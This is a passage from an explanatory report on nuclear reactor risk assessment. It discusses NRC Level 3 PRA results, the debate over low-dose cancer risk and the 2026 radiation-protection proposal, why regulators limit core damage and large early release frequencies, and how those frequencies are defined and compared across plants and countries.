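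Ending the release sooner still reduces the cancer risk. When the staff assumed that every release stopped 36 hours after operators would switch to their severe accident guidelines, the 2020-FLEX cancer risk fell by over 70 percent. The early fatality risk hardly changed, because most of the material in the fast releases had already escaped by then.

The staff also calculated that an accident causing more than one fatal cancer within 100 miles would happen about 62 times in a million years, or once in 16,000 years. The containment fails or is bypassed only 47 times in a million years, so in some of these accidents it must hold but leak. Such a leak can cause more than one fatal cancer in the calculation because very small doses are added up over a large population. The NRC doesn't expect anyone to be able to detect the extra cancers in health statistics.

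### Fires, earthquakes and winds

Sancaktar and colleagues extended the calculation to other hazards at power. The table gives the average individual risk of fatal cancer within 10 miles, per billion reactor-critical-years.

| Hazard | Circa-2012 | 2020-FLEX |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events and floods | 26 | 9.7 |
| Fires inside the plant | 25 | 22 |
| Earthquakes | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| High winds | 6.3 | 2.4 |
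| All hazards at power | 65 | 40 |

With FLEX, fires contribute 55 percent of the cancer risk, close to their share of core damage frequency. Slow overpressure and late burns dominate the cancer risk for every hazard. Strong earthquake shaking can also stop the containment from sealing, and such failures add 12 percent in the Circa-2012 case.

The early fatality risk from all hazards is 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ per reactor-critical-year, or 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ with FLEX. Internal events and earthquakes contribute over 80 percent of the Circa-2012 figure. Fires contribute little because the analysts ruled out interfacing-system breaks in fires. In most of the piping paths, either the leak would be too small to matter or fire could not open enough of the valves. For the most violent earthquakes, the staff assigned all core damage to an interfacing-system break because that was the most pessimistic choice for early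 deaths. Part of the earthquake result comes from that assumption.

The staff also plotted how often accidents would exceed each level of individual cancer risk. For every hazard, the curve drops more steeply beyond a risk of about 5 in 10,000, which is close to the average risks in the Circa-2012 table above. The steeper drop fits the explanation that relocation limits the individual dose.

### The dispute over small doses

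These results depend heavily on the no-threshold model. When the NRC staff counted cancers only from doses above 5 rem in a year or 10 rem in a lifetime, the calculated cancer risk fell to less than a hundredth of its original value.

The drop is so large partly because of the return guideline. People go home when their dose is below 0.5 rem a year, a tenth of the yearly cutoff, and at that rate they would take over 20 years to reach the lifetime cutoff. The test therefore sets most of the calculated harm to zero. A lower cutoff would presumably count more of it.

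The staff took their cutoff from a 2010 position statement by the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety. In 2019 the society dropped the numbers and advised only against estimating risks from doses near or below natural background. Specialists who favor a threshold haven't agreed on where to put it.

The harm from low doses is hard to measure because cancer is so common. In its 2026 proposal on radiation protection, the NRC cites an estimate that 20 percent of Americans will die of solid cancers in any case. It also quotes the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many countries follow, as saying that data on atomic bomb survivors show cancer risk rising in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem, and that below this level chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

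If 0.5 rem adds 1 death per 4,000 people, then by a rough calculation researchers would need about 20 million exposed and 20 million unexposed people to distinguish the increase from chance. They would also have to rule out small differences in smoking between the two groups. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, describes the same difficulty in separating the effects of low doses from other causes.

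Failing to detect an effect is not evidence of a threshold, and the NRC has refused to treat it as such. In 2015 the agency received three petitions to abandon the no-threshold model, based largely on the theory of hormesis, which holds that low doses are good for people. The petitioners also wanted to raise the yearly dose limit for workers from 5 to 10 rem and the public's limit to match. The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021, noting that none of the authoritative scientific advisory bodies supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

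In May 2025 President Trump directed the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to reconsider both the model and the rule based on it. That rule requires operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already under the legal limits. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the resulting proposal appeared on July 15, 2026, and would be the biggest revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991.

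The proposal would replace ALARA with a requirement that operators take stricter measures as doses approach the dose limits. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the draft text keeps the model's no-threshold assumption, and in a press release, the NRC (2026) promised to maintain the existing limits for workers and the public. The NRC argues that its standards are sound but that people have applied them without a reasonable stopping point. It expects the changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year.

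Critics see a contradiction in accepting the model while dropping the rule based on it, a point made in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, McDermott (2026) reported that NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". McDermott also reported that the Department of Energy had already stopped using ALARA. According to AIP, speakers at an earlier meeting said to expect the final NRC rules in November 2026.

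ALARA governs exposure from licensed activities, so abolishing it would not necessarily change how analysts calculate cancers after an accident. Keeping the no-threshold model matters more for a Level 3 PRA. If the NRC adopted a cutoff like the one in the staff's test, the calculated cancer risk of every US plant could fall sharply without any change in the plants.

### What the calculation leaves out or handles poorly

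The straight-line plume model suits flat, open country. Valleys channel the wind, hills block it, and sea breezes can reverse it within hours. At Fukushima, the worst contamination on land formed a strip to the northwest, where rain and snow brought the plume down. The strip reached villages well outside the initial evacuation zone.

Averaging over many weather trials cancels some of the error, but it doesn't help with predictions for a particular town. In the early 2000s, the NRC commissioned a comparison of MACCS with a more detailed transport model. The averages mostly agreed within a factor of two, but the test area was the plains of Oklahoma and Kansas, where a straight-line model should do best. Newer versions of MACCS can use a model that lets plumes change direction.

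Long-term displacement is measured mainly by its cost and the number of people displaced. MACCS has no health model for depression, lost work or the breakup of a community. The cancer figure is therefore misleading on its own, since a stricter return guideline lowers the cancer risk by keeping more people away from home for longer. Sancaktar and colleagues' overview gives only the two fatality risks and leaves contaminated land, relocation and cost to a more detailed volume. Some other studies report these results together. For example, the NRC's work on containment protection for boiling water reactors covers early deaths, cancers and land contamination.

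The most serious omission is probably deaths caused by evacuation. More than 150,000 people left their homes after the Fukushima accident, and none died of acute radiation sickness. But about 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after hurried evacuations, some after long bus journeys without medical care. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have since certified more than 2,300 disaster-related deaths, many among elderly people whose health declined after they moved. That total includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so it can't all be attributed to the reactor accident.

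MACCS counts only deaths from radiation, so it leaves out deaths caused by evacuation. If moving people kills 1 in 1,000 of them, and each rem causes 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people, an evacuation saves lives only if it spares people more than 2 rem on average, which happens to equal the first-year guideline for relocation. If the reactor accident had caused all the certified deaths in Fukushima, the death rate among 150,000 evacuees would be about 1.5 percent, and the break-even dose would be about 30 rem. The true break-even dose must be lower, but it could be high for frail patients, because moving them is dangerous and few would live long enough to develop a radiation-induced cancer.

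## Why do regulators limit core damage instead of deaths?

The NRC has had numerical objectives for deaths from reactor accidents since 1986, but its staff seldom compare a plant with them. They look instead at core damage frequency, which should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and large early release frequency (LERF), which should be below 1 in 100,000. LERF counts only releases large and early enough to kill people nearby before they evacuate. Both are surrogate metrics, quantities that regulators limit in order to limit a harm that comes later in an accident.

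### Two objectives set against everyday risks

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident prompted the NRC to write down how safe a plant should be. The resulting 1986 policy statement sets two qualitative goals. The first is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any member of the public. The second is that the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

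To make these goals measurable, the Commission added two quantitative health objectives (QHOs), each set at 0.1 percent of an ordinary risk. *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), from the utilities' research institute EPRI, gives the usual numbers.

| | Early death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Average person within 1 mile of the site boundary | Average person within 10 miles |
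| Ordinary risk per year | 5 in 10,000, from all accidents | 2 in 1,000, from all cancers |
| Objective per year | 5 in 10 million (5 × 10⁻⁷) | 2 in a million (2 × 10⁻⁶) |

The ordinary risks come from 1970s data, when car crashes caused about half of accidental deaths. White (2024) compares them with recent figures in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for a think tank that promotes advanced reactors. By 2022 the accidental death rate had risen to 6.8 in 10,000, mostly because of drug overdoses, and the cancer death rate had fallen to 1.4 in 1,000. If the NRC simply substituted the new figures, it would allow nuclear plants to cause more early deaths because more Americans were dying of overdoses. White doubts that overdoses belong among the accidents to which people are "generally exposed".

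White also defends the old cancer rate as cautious because it is at least as high as the rate in every population group. That seems backward, since a higher ordinary rate makes the objective looser. Asian and Pacific Islander Americans had a rate of 0.9 in 1,000 in 2022, so the fixed objective is about 0.2 percent of their ordinary cancer risk, twice what the Commission intended. This matters little in practice because calculated risks are usually far below either version of the objective.

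The NRC treats the cancer objective as its measure of risk to society, but the number of people at risk drops out of the calculation. In simplified form, White's version is

average risk = Σⱼ fⱼ × (deathsⱼ / population) = Σⱼ fⱼ × pⱼ

where fⱼ is the frequency of release j and pⱼ is the average person's chance of dying from it. Suppose that chance, summed over all releases, is 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year. With 10,000 people living within 10 miles, the plant would cause one fatal cancer among them about every 1,500 years on average. With a million people, it would cause one every 15 years. Both plants have the same margin to the objective.

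A 1983 draft of the policy averaged the cancer risk over 50 miles, and the Commission reduced this to 10 miles in the final version. According to Travers, a larger circle would have lowered the average because people farther away get smaller doses. When the NRC weighs the costs and benefits of a new rule, however, its staff add up the doses to everyone within 50 miles, so the total depends on how many people live there.

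### The core damage number came before its derivation

The NRC's draft goals of 1982 and 1983 included a core melt frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The Commission left this limit out of the 1986 statement, stating only that it aimed for reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident would happen at a US plant. Callan (1998) reports in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the staff proposed the limit again in 1989 and the Commission approved it in June 1990. The commissioners called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules about preventing accidents.

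The limit on LERF has a different origin. In its 1986 statement, the Commission had asked the staff to study a limit of 1 in a million per year on large releases of any kind. By 1993 the staff had concluded that this limit would be much stricter than the health objectives however they defined "large", and the Commission let them stop work on a definition. Later in the decade the staff needed a release limit for a guide on changes to individual plants, so they used the consequence results in NUREG-1150 to work back from the early death objective to a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year.

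The staff therefore derived the LERF limit from a health objective, but the core damage limit was an older number that happened to satisfy one. In 1996, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that the health objectives alone could permit a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 per year, but it still wanted to keep the limit at 1 in 10,000 and make it a fundamental goal. In a fleet of 100 reactors, a frequency of 1 in 1,000 would mean a core damage accident every ten years on average.

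In a 1997 memo, Shirley Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, gave arguments for and against making core damage a fundamental goal. She noted that a limit derived from the health objectives might be unacceptably high, and that a separate core damage goal would express the principle of defense in depth. But she also noted that several operating plants exceeded 1 in 10,000 by their owners' own estimates, and that the number was hard to justify by the risk to society. Callan's staff thought the public might find core damage easier to understand than health risks, but warned that a core damage goal with no matching release goal could suggest that containment hardly mattered.

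Few people outside the agency wanted a change. At a public workshop in November 1999, industry representatives objected that promoting the surrogates would in effect create a much stricter safety goal. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, and doubted that current PRAs were valid. Travers recommended in 2000 that both numbers stay subsidiary. The Commission never rewrote the 1986 statement, so the surrogates' influence comes from guidance and daily use.

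### Working back from deaths to frequencies

The NRC published the arithmetic in 2007, in an appendix to NUREG-1860, a study of how it might license future reactors. The staff divided each health objective by the chance that an average person nearby would die if the accident happened:

highest acceptable frequency = health objective / chance of death given the accident

The probabilities come from NUREG-1150's results for Surry, a plant in Virginia. The calculation for each objective assumes that one very severe type of release accounts for all the risk.

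| | Early death and LERF | Fatal cancer and core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Health objective per year | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance of death given the accident | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Highest acceptable frequency | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Surrogate limit | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Risk of death at the surrogate limit | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share of the health objective | 60% | 20% |

In the cancer column, the staff assumed that every core damage accident leads to a large release through a failed containment. A plant that meets the core damage limit should therefore meet the cancer objective even if its containment never works.

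White calls both calculations extremely conservative, but his tables support that much better for cancer than for early death. The release behind the 0.03 chance of early death has a frequency of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year and causes 8 percent of Surry's early death risk. The average chance across the seven releases that dominate that risk is about 0.011, so the staff used a value about three times the average. The release behind the 0.004 for cancer has a frequency of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year and causes only 0.2 percent of the cancer risk. Surry's total cancer risk was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per year, and NUREG-1150 put its core damage frequency from internal events at about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Dividing the risk by the frequency gives an average chance of 0.00004 per core damage accident, a hundredth of the value the staff used.

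Both surrogates also depend on one plant, Surry, and one type of reactor. Each Surry reactor produced 2,441 megawatts of heat, so a 5-megawatt microreactor would contain about 1/500 as much radioactive material. If health risk were the only concern, a limit derived for Surry would be far too strict for the microreactor.

### Testing the surrogates on the reference plant

The next table repeats the division with newer results, using the frequencies and cancer risks in the Level 3 project's overviews. It gives the average person's chance of a fatal cancer per core damage accident.

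| Hazard | Circa-2012 | 2020-FLEX |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events and floods | 0.00040 | 0.00036 |
| Fires inside the plant | 0.00041 | 0.00041 |
| Earthquakes | 0.00071 | 0.00073 |
| High winds | 0.00046 | 0.00049 |
| All hazards at power | 0.00043 | 0.00043 |

The values are about a tenth of the 0.004 in NUREG-1860. They differ by no more than a factor of two across hazards, and FLEX hardly changes them, so core damage frequency is a good guide to individual cancer risk at this plant. One reason is probably that relocation caps the dose people receive in any accident. Another is that the containment fails in most of the accidents.

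The newer average is still ten times the 1990 average for Surry. NUREG-1150 expected Surry's containment to survive most core damage accidents, while the Level 3 staff followed accidents for seven days and counted few late repairs by crews. EPRI estimated in 2018 that a plant exactly at the core damage limit would have a cancer risk 70 to 300 times below the objective. The reference plant's results give a factor of about 47, which is still a large margin but smaller than EPRI's estimate.

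A plant can fail the core damage test and easily pass the health test. The core damage frequencies in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project, Volume 4* (Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues, 2023) add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-critical-year for all hazards in the Circa-2012 case, which is 1.5 times the guideline. The cancer risk in the same case is 3 percent of the objective. With FLEX and the new pump seals, the total frequency drops to 9.3 × 10⁻⁵, just under the guideline, and the cancer risk drops to 2 percent of the objective.

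The reactor's cancer risk would reach the objective only if core damage occurred about once every 215 years. At that rate, 100 such reactors would have a core damage accident roughly every two years, yet each plant would still just meet the cancer objective.

LERF does much worse in this test. For internal events and floods in the Circa-2012 case, the early death risk is 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ per year and LERF is 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ per year. The average person's chance of early death from a large early release is therefore about 4 in 10 million, about 80,000 times lower than the 0.03 in NUREG-1860. The reactor would reach the early death objective only if it had more than one large early release a year.

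Much of the difference comes from slower accidents and faster evacuation in the models. EPRI cites the NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, which simulated selected severe accidents at three plants in detail. Cores took longer to melt in these simulations than in older studies, so people had more time to leave and more radioactive material settled inside the plant. The NRC team described the risk of early death in the accidents it studied as "essentially zero". EPRI concluded that large early release frequency (LERF) may not be a very meaningful basis for decisions. That conclusion depends on evacuations going roughly as planned. The NRC tested delays from damaged bridges and failed traffic signals, which made no significant difference to cancer risk at Peach Bottom and Surry.

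LERF is also a poor guide to changes in risk. FLEX and the new seals cut LERF by 39 percent at the reference plant but cut the risk of early death by only 6 percent. An unscrubbed break in piping outside the containment is about 35 times as likely to kill a given person nearby as a tube rupture after core damage, but both count equally toward LERF.

Results from one sparsely populated site cannot show how the whole US fleet compares with the health objectives. Sancaktar, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project, Volume 3x*, describe a "substantial margin" to those objectives but warn that it can vary with a plant's design and location.

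### What the limits do in practice

The surrogates affect owners most directly when they ask to change a plant or its procedures, such as by keeping a diesel generator out of service longer for repairs or testing a valve less often. The NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998) announced Regulatory Guide 1.174, which describes how to use PRA to justify such a change. In 1990 the Commission had told its staff not to use the safety goals for specific licensing decisions, but in January 1997 it tentatively agreed to let them do so.

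The current version, NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, sorts proposed changes by how much they would raise the two frequencies. All values are per reactor-year.

| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in LERF | Response from NRC staff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | They will consider it, unless the plant's total seems well above the guideline |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | They will consider it if the totals are below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for LERF |
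| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | They normally will not consider it |

Suppose the reference plant's owner proposed a longer repair time that would raise core damage frequency by 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The NRC would consider the request for the updated plant, whose total is just below 10⁻⁴, but would normally turn it down for the 2012 plant. In either case, the change would add about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per year to the average cancer risk, less than a thousandth of the objective.

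Regulators are not supposed to judge the change by the numbers alone. The owner must also show that the plant still complies with the regulations and keeps adequate safety margins and defense in depth, and must monitor the effects of the change. Owners must also track how earlier changes add up, because otherwise they could divide a large increase in risk into several small ones.

NRC inspectors use the same scale. When they find a fault at a plant, the staff estimate how much it raised core damage frequency and assign the fault a color. A fault that raised the frequency by less than 10⁻⁶ is green, and one that raised it by more than 10⁻⁴ is red and brings much closer supervision.

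### Reasons for stopping short of deaths

The most practical reason is that estimating deaths takes more work. According to the NRC, only a Level 3 PRA can directly estimate the risks that the health objectives limit, and few owners have one. The industry standard that the NRC endorses for judging PRA quality covers core damage and large early releases at power. An owner who wanted to justify a plant change by estimating deaths would have to do most of the analysis without that standard, even if the change involved a single pump.

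Travers gave two further arguments for LERF in 2000. LERF avoids the uncertainties of Level 3 calculations, and it depends on things the plant's owner controls, such as the reliability of its generators. If regulators judged plants by deaths, a utility's result might also change with things it doesn't control, such as the wind direction or the county's evacuation.

The second argument is stronger than the first. A surrogate still depends on an uncertain estimate of consequences, which the NRC made once, for Surry, and used to set the limit. An owner who calculates LERF today doesn't use the 0.03 from that estimate, so the result looks more certain than its connection to deaths is.

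A fixed limit also doesn't account for differences between sites that do affect individual risk, such as local weather and how fast people can leave. In 1996, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested that the staff look into deriving a separate LERF limit for each site. A single national limit is simpler, but it means the same limit applies to a plant near a congested town and one in open farmland.

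Some countries do regulate the calculated risk of death. The United Kingdom has numerical targets for the risk of death to people outside a site, and the Netherlands has criteria for both each person's risk and accidents that kill many people at once.

Callan's staff also suggested a reason other than convenience for limiting core damage. By setting a core damage goal, the Commission would make clear that it wants to prevent such accidents whether or not they seriously harm public health. If regulators see core damage as partly bad in itself, that would explain why they kept a limit so much stricter than the health objectives require.

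### Late releases, land and lost homes

Two plants can have the same core damage frequency and large early release frequency but very different frequencies of late releases. Suppose each has 50 core damage accidents and 0.5 large early releases per million reactor-years. One has a filtered vent that stops nearly all late releases. The other has no vent, and its containment fails late in 70 percent of core damage accidents, or 35 times per million reactor-years.

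The reference plant is closer to the second. With FLEX, it has about 17 large releases per million reactor-critical-years from internal events and floods, of which only 0.57 count toward LERF. The late failures excluded from LERF cause almost all of the calculated cancers and can contaminate large areas. New designs must also meet limits on containment failure and on large releases at any time, but Regulatory Guide 1.174 has no numerical limit on late releases from existing plants.

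The health objectives cover only deaths, so they don't fill this gap. A plant could meet both objectives even if an accident left a town empty for decades, as long as officials evacuated people in time.

The Commission deliberately left a goal for land contamination out of the policy. Callan's staff observed in 1998 that the Chernobyl accident was fresh in the commissioners' minds when they approved the policy. The staff thought such a goal would show how seriously the Commission took contaminated land, but worried that it might weaken the agency's focus on health. In 2000 Travers recommended against a numerical goal, partly because the available programs were poor at predicting contamination far from a plant. He proposed instead a general statement that nuclear plants should have no adverse impact on the environment.

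That technical objection has weakened as the programs have improved, but a regulator would still have to choose a standard for letting people return before it could set a limit. The NRC counts lost land and property when it weighs the costs and benefits of a new rule. This affects whether the agency orders an improvement, but it doesn't set a limit on a plant's contamination risk.

A core damage frequency limit of 1 in 10,000 gives some protection against displacement and economic loss as well as cancer, because almost any accident that contaminates a large area starts with a damaged core. Nobody derived the limit from displacement or economic loss, but if the NRC relaxed it to match the cancer objective, evacuations and abandoned homes would increase too. This is probably the best argument for keeping a limit that looks far too strict by the health objectives. The protection is still crude,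 because an owner who installs a filtered vent to protect the surrounding land gets little or no credit for it under either surrogate.

### The argument over Level 3 studies in 2026

The Level 3 project raised the question of whether more owners should calculate deaths directly. In its May 2026 notice, the NRC said the draft summary identifies potential uses for the results and topics for further research, but it announced no new requirement. Anderson sent the industry's comments in July to try to prevent one. She opposed Level 3 PRAs across the existing fleet, as well as widespread studies of shutdown risk and of accidents at several reactors at once. She wants the NRC to define a regulatory purpose and show that the benefits justify the cost before it commits significantly more resources. She accepts that a Level 3 PRA may be valuable for advanced reactors but says the agency should not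 require one.

Her argument is convincing for routine decisions at a plant like the reference plant. Cancer risk there is so nearly proportional to core damage frequency that an owner who knows the core damage frequency would learn little by calculating the cancer risk. Her argument is less convincing as a reason to stop doing Level 3 PRAs altogether. Anderson cites the very large margins to the safety goals as a key finding, but the NRC needed a Level 3 PRA to show how large they are at the reference plant. Without studies of other sites, nobody can tell how far the result applies to a plant with a smaller containment or a slower evacuation.

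Core damage has no obvious meaning for some advanced reactors. The fuel in a molten salt reactor, for example, is already liquid, so its designer needs another measure. According to Sancaktar, Wood and colleagues, companies using one NRC-endorsed licensing method must perform Level 3 analyses. But in March 2024 the Commission refused to make the health objectives a requirement in Part 53, its new licensing rules for advanced reactors. White reports that all four commissioners thought this would make the rules too inflexible.

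The NRC is rewriting many of its rules under Executive Order 14300, and Anderson presents the project's results as technical support for that effort. The July 2026 proposal on radiation protection would barely change how analysts use PRA, but another 2026 proposal is more relevant. Under the heading "Determinate and Data-Backed Thresholds for Reactor Safety Assessments", the NRC would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to its main reactor regulations, along with draft guidance. The same proposal would let a company start building a plant once the NRC formally accepts its application for review, subject to conditions on safety, security and the environment.

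The boundary between design-basis accidents and rarer ones matters because designers must show, with deliberately cautious analysis, that a plant can withstand the first kind, but can usually treat the rarer ones more leniently. If the boundary is a frequency, a PRA result could determine how strictly the rules apply to a particular accident. The frequency of a single accident type can be less certain than the total, as with weather-related power losses at the reference plant. For accidents that have never happened, a "data-backed" threshold would also depend on modeled frequencies, so an owner could move an accident across the threshold by changing an assumption.

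## Can reported core damage and release frequencies be compared?

The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* implied about one core melt every 200 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) estimated the same rate for core damage in the current US fleet. They call the match largely a coincidence, since the 1975 total left out fires, floods and earthquakes. Before comparing two frequencies, a reader has to check that both count the same events, cover the same hazards and use the same units.

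### What counts as core damage

The US industry standard defines core damage as the uncovering and heating of the core until analysts expect "prolonged clad oxidation and severe fuel damage". The damage must involve enough of the core to harm people off the site if the contents escaped. The definition gives no temperature or water level, so analysts choose a measurable criterion. In NUREG-1150, a pressurized water reactor reached core damage when the water fell to the top of the fuel, but a boiling water reactor reached it only when the water was two feet above the bottom of the fuel. Other studies use the temperature of the hottest cladding, often 2,200 °F, or the temperature of the coolant leaving the core. The Level 3 project's staff treated an average coolant temperature of 1,200 °F at the core exit as the sign that core damage was imminent.

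In the simulated blackout at the reference plant, the cladding reached 2,200 °F an hour and a half after the water dropped below the top of the fuel. If a crew restored cooling during that interval, an analyst using the water level would count the accident as core damage, but an analyst using the cladding temperature would not. If a fifth of the crews that had not restored cooling before the interval did so during it, the core damage frequency for that sequence would be a fifth lower under the temperature criterion.

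Core melt is a later stage than core damage. At Three Mile Island, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered, and another 80 minutes passed before large amounts of it moved. Some analysts treat the two terms as equivalent because few accidents would stop in so short a time. That is reasonable unless the model credits equipment that starts working after the core is uncovered.

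Canadian reactors need a different scheme because their fuel sits in hundreds of separate pressure tubes, which pass through a tank of cool heavy water. If the normal cooling fails, the tank can absorb heat from the tubes, so fuel may overheat in many of them while the core keeps its shape. Plant owners in Ontario have sorted accidents into nine fuel damage categories, and only the two worst count as severe core damage. In these, the core loses its structure, either quickly because the reactor failed to shut down or slowly because the tank's cooling failed too. The middle categories include accidents in which the tank is the last means of cooling, and the mildest involve a single tube or no fuel failure. A Canadian severe core damage frequency therefore leaves out some accidents with widespread fuel damage, and a US analyst would have to examine the categories it excludes before treating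 it as a CDF.

### What counts as a large release

The US standard also defines a large early release qualitatively. The release must be rapid and unmitigated, and must occur "before effective implementation of offsite emergency response", so that early health effects are possible. This link to evacuation dates from a 1997 draft of the NRC's guide on plant changes. In NUREG-1150, "early" meant that containment failed before the reactor vessel did or soon afterward (within minutes at a pressurized water reactor or two hours at a boiling water reactor).

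Kang and Jae, in *Determination of Large Early Release Frequency Used in PSA*, list four working definitions:

- any early containment failure or bypass, including a failure to seal the building
- a release above set thresholds for size and timing, with 3 percent of the core's iodine, cesium or tellurium as the size threshold
- a release of at least 10 percent of the iodine
- a release that would cause at least one early death off the site

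The Level 3 project uses a definition of the second kind. It counts a release category toward LERF if more than 4 percent of the iodine escapes and the warning time is under 3.5 hours. This gives a Circa-2012 LERF for internal events and floods of 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-critical-year. The first definition in the list would give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The fourth would give practically zero, because every release category averages far less than one early death.

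The time limit matters more than the size limit at this plant. Tube ruptures after core damage give about three hours' warning, so a limit of 2.5 hours would exclude them and cut LERF by 64 percent. Without a time limit, late burns would count because they release 4.3 percent of the iodine, and the frequency would rise roughly tenfold.

The NRC staff used a separate rule for large release frequency (LRF). They added up the frequencies of all release categories with a failed or bypassed containment, except those in which sprays or other processes kept the release about as small as leakage from an intact building. The Circa-2012 LRF is 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-critical-year, 47 times the LERF for the same plant and accidents.

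Several countries define a large release by the amount of cesium-137 released, in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of becquerels. *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants* (Kim and Kim, 2018) gives the frequency limits for Canada, Finland and Sweden.

| Country | Large release | Frequency limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 100 TBq of cesium-137 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
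| Finland | 100 TBq of cesium-137 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sweden | 100 TBq of cesium-137 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| United Kingdom | 200 TBq of cesium-137, 10,000 TBq of iodine-131, or 200 TBq of other isotopes | – |

These thresholds are meant mainly to protect land. Kim and Kim trace the 100 TBq figure to 0.1 percent of the core inventory of a reactor producing 1,800 megawatts of heat. They simulated a release of that size from a large Korean reactor. In the simulation, no one received a dose high enough to cause acute illness, and most of the area stayed below the level at which US guidance recommends sheltering or evacuation. With a release of 1,000 TBq, several areas exceeded that level. They assumed average wind and no rain, so a real release of 100 TBq could contaminate some places much more heavily.

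The project's LRF is probably close to what a Canadian or Finnish analyst would calculate. The NRC staff used a threshold of 0.029 percent of the core's cesium to determine when a release became large. For a reactor holding 4 × 10¹⁷ becquerels of cesium-137, that is about 116 TBq. Slow overpressure releases 1 percent of the cesium, or about 4,000 TBq, which would count as large in any of these countries. It doesn't count toward LERF because people have more than a day to leave.

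The definitions also classify past accidents differently. The estimates below are from Siu and colleagues, with times measured from the start of the accident.

| Accident | Release (TBq) | First release | Evacuation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 0.55 of iodine-131 | 3 hours | 54 hours |
| Chernobyl | 85,000 of cesium-137 | at once | 10.5 hours |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 11,000 of cesium-137 | 15 hours | 6 hours |

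All three accidents damaged at least one core. Fukushima's release was 110 times the Canadian threshold, but evacuation began before any radioactive material escaped, so Siu and colleagues count only Chernobyl as a large early release. Even classifying Chernobyl this way takes some judgment, because nobody living off the site died from radiation soon after the accident.

### What else has to match

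AREVA and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report for the British version of the EPR, reports a core damage frequency of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. This is about one ninetieth of the reference plant's Circa-2012 figure of 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, but the two figures differ in most of the ways that affect a comparison.

| | Reference plant, Circa-2012 | UK EPR |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Operating, as it was in 2012 | Design, not yet built |
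| Hazards | Internal events and floods | Internal events, fires, floods and loss of the cooling water source |
| Operating modes | At power | At power and shut down |
| Unit | Reactor-critical-year | Reactor-year |
| Time modeled | 24 hours, extended to 72 in some cases | 24 hours, with longer cases tested separately |
| Cutoff for cut sets | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Portable equipment | No credit | Not among the key assumptions |

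Scope usually affects the comparison most. The reference plant's figure more than doubles when fires, earthquakes and winds are added, and Wood and colleagues report shutdown risk separately. The choice of unit makes a difference of only about 10 percent for a reactor that runs 90 percent of the year.

Modeling a longer period can only add accidents to the total, unless analysts also credit later repairs. This affects releases most, as the reference plant's late containment failures showed.

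A suitable cutoff depends on the size of the total CDF. The reference plant's CDF is 65 million times its cutoff of 10⁻¹². The EPR's CDF is only about 700,000 times that cutoff, so using it for the EPR could discard cut sets that make up a noticeable share of the total. AREVA and EDF used a cutoff a thousand times lower and needed more than 11,000 cut sets to cover 95 percent of their total.

A point estimate comes from running the model once with a single value for each input, and a mean comes from Monte Carlo sampling. For the EPR, the point estimate was 7.1 × 10⁻⁷, the mean 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ and the median 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. Comparing the EPR's median with another plant's point estimate would make the EPR look about a quarter safer than comparing the two point estimates would.

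The EPR's 95th percentile was only 3.9 times its 5th. In most of the full-scope studies from the 1980s that Siu and colleagues reviewed, the ratio was close to 10 or higher. The EPR's range is surprisingly narrow for a reactor that nobody had operated, and it reflects only uncertainty in the reliability data. AREVA and EDF were still waiting for operating procedures specific to the British plant, and assumed in their estimates of human error that these would be complete and well written.

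### Putting the two plants on the same basis

Some of the mismatches can be corrected using published figures. The next table gives frequencies per million reactor-years. In every row after the first, the reference plant is assumed to run 90 percent of the time.

| Basis | Reference plant | UK EPR | Ratio |
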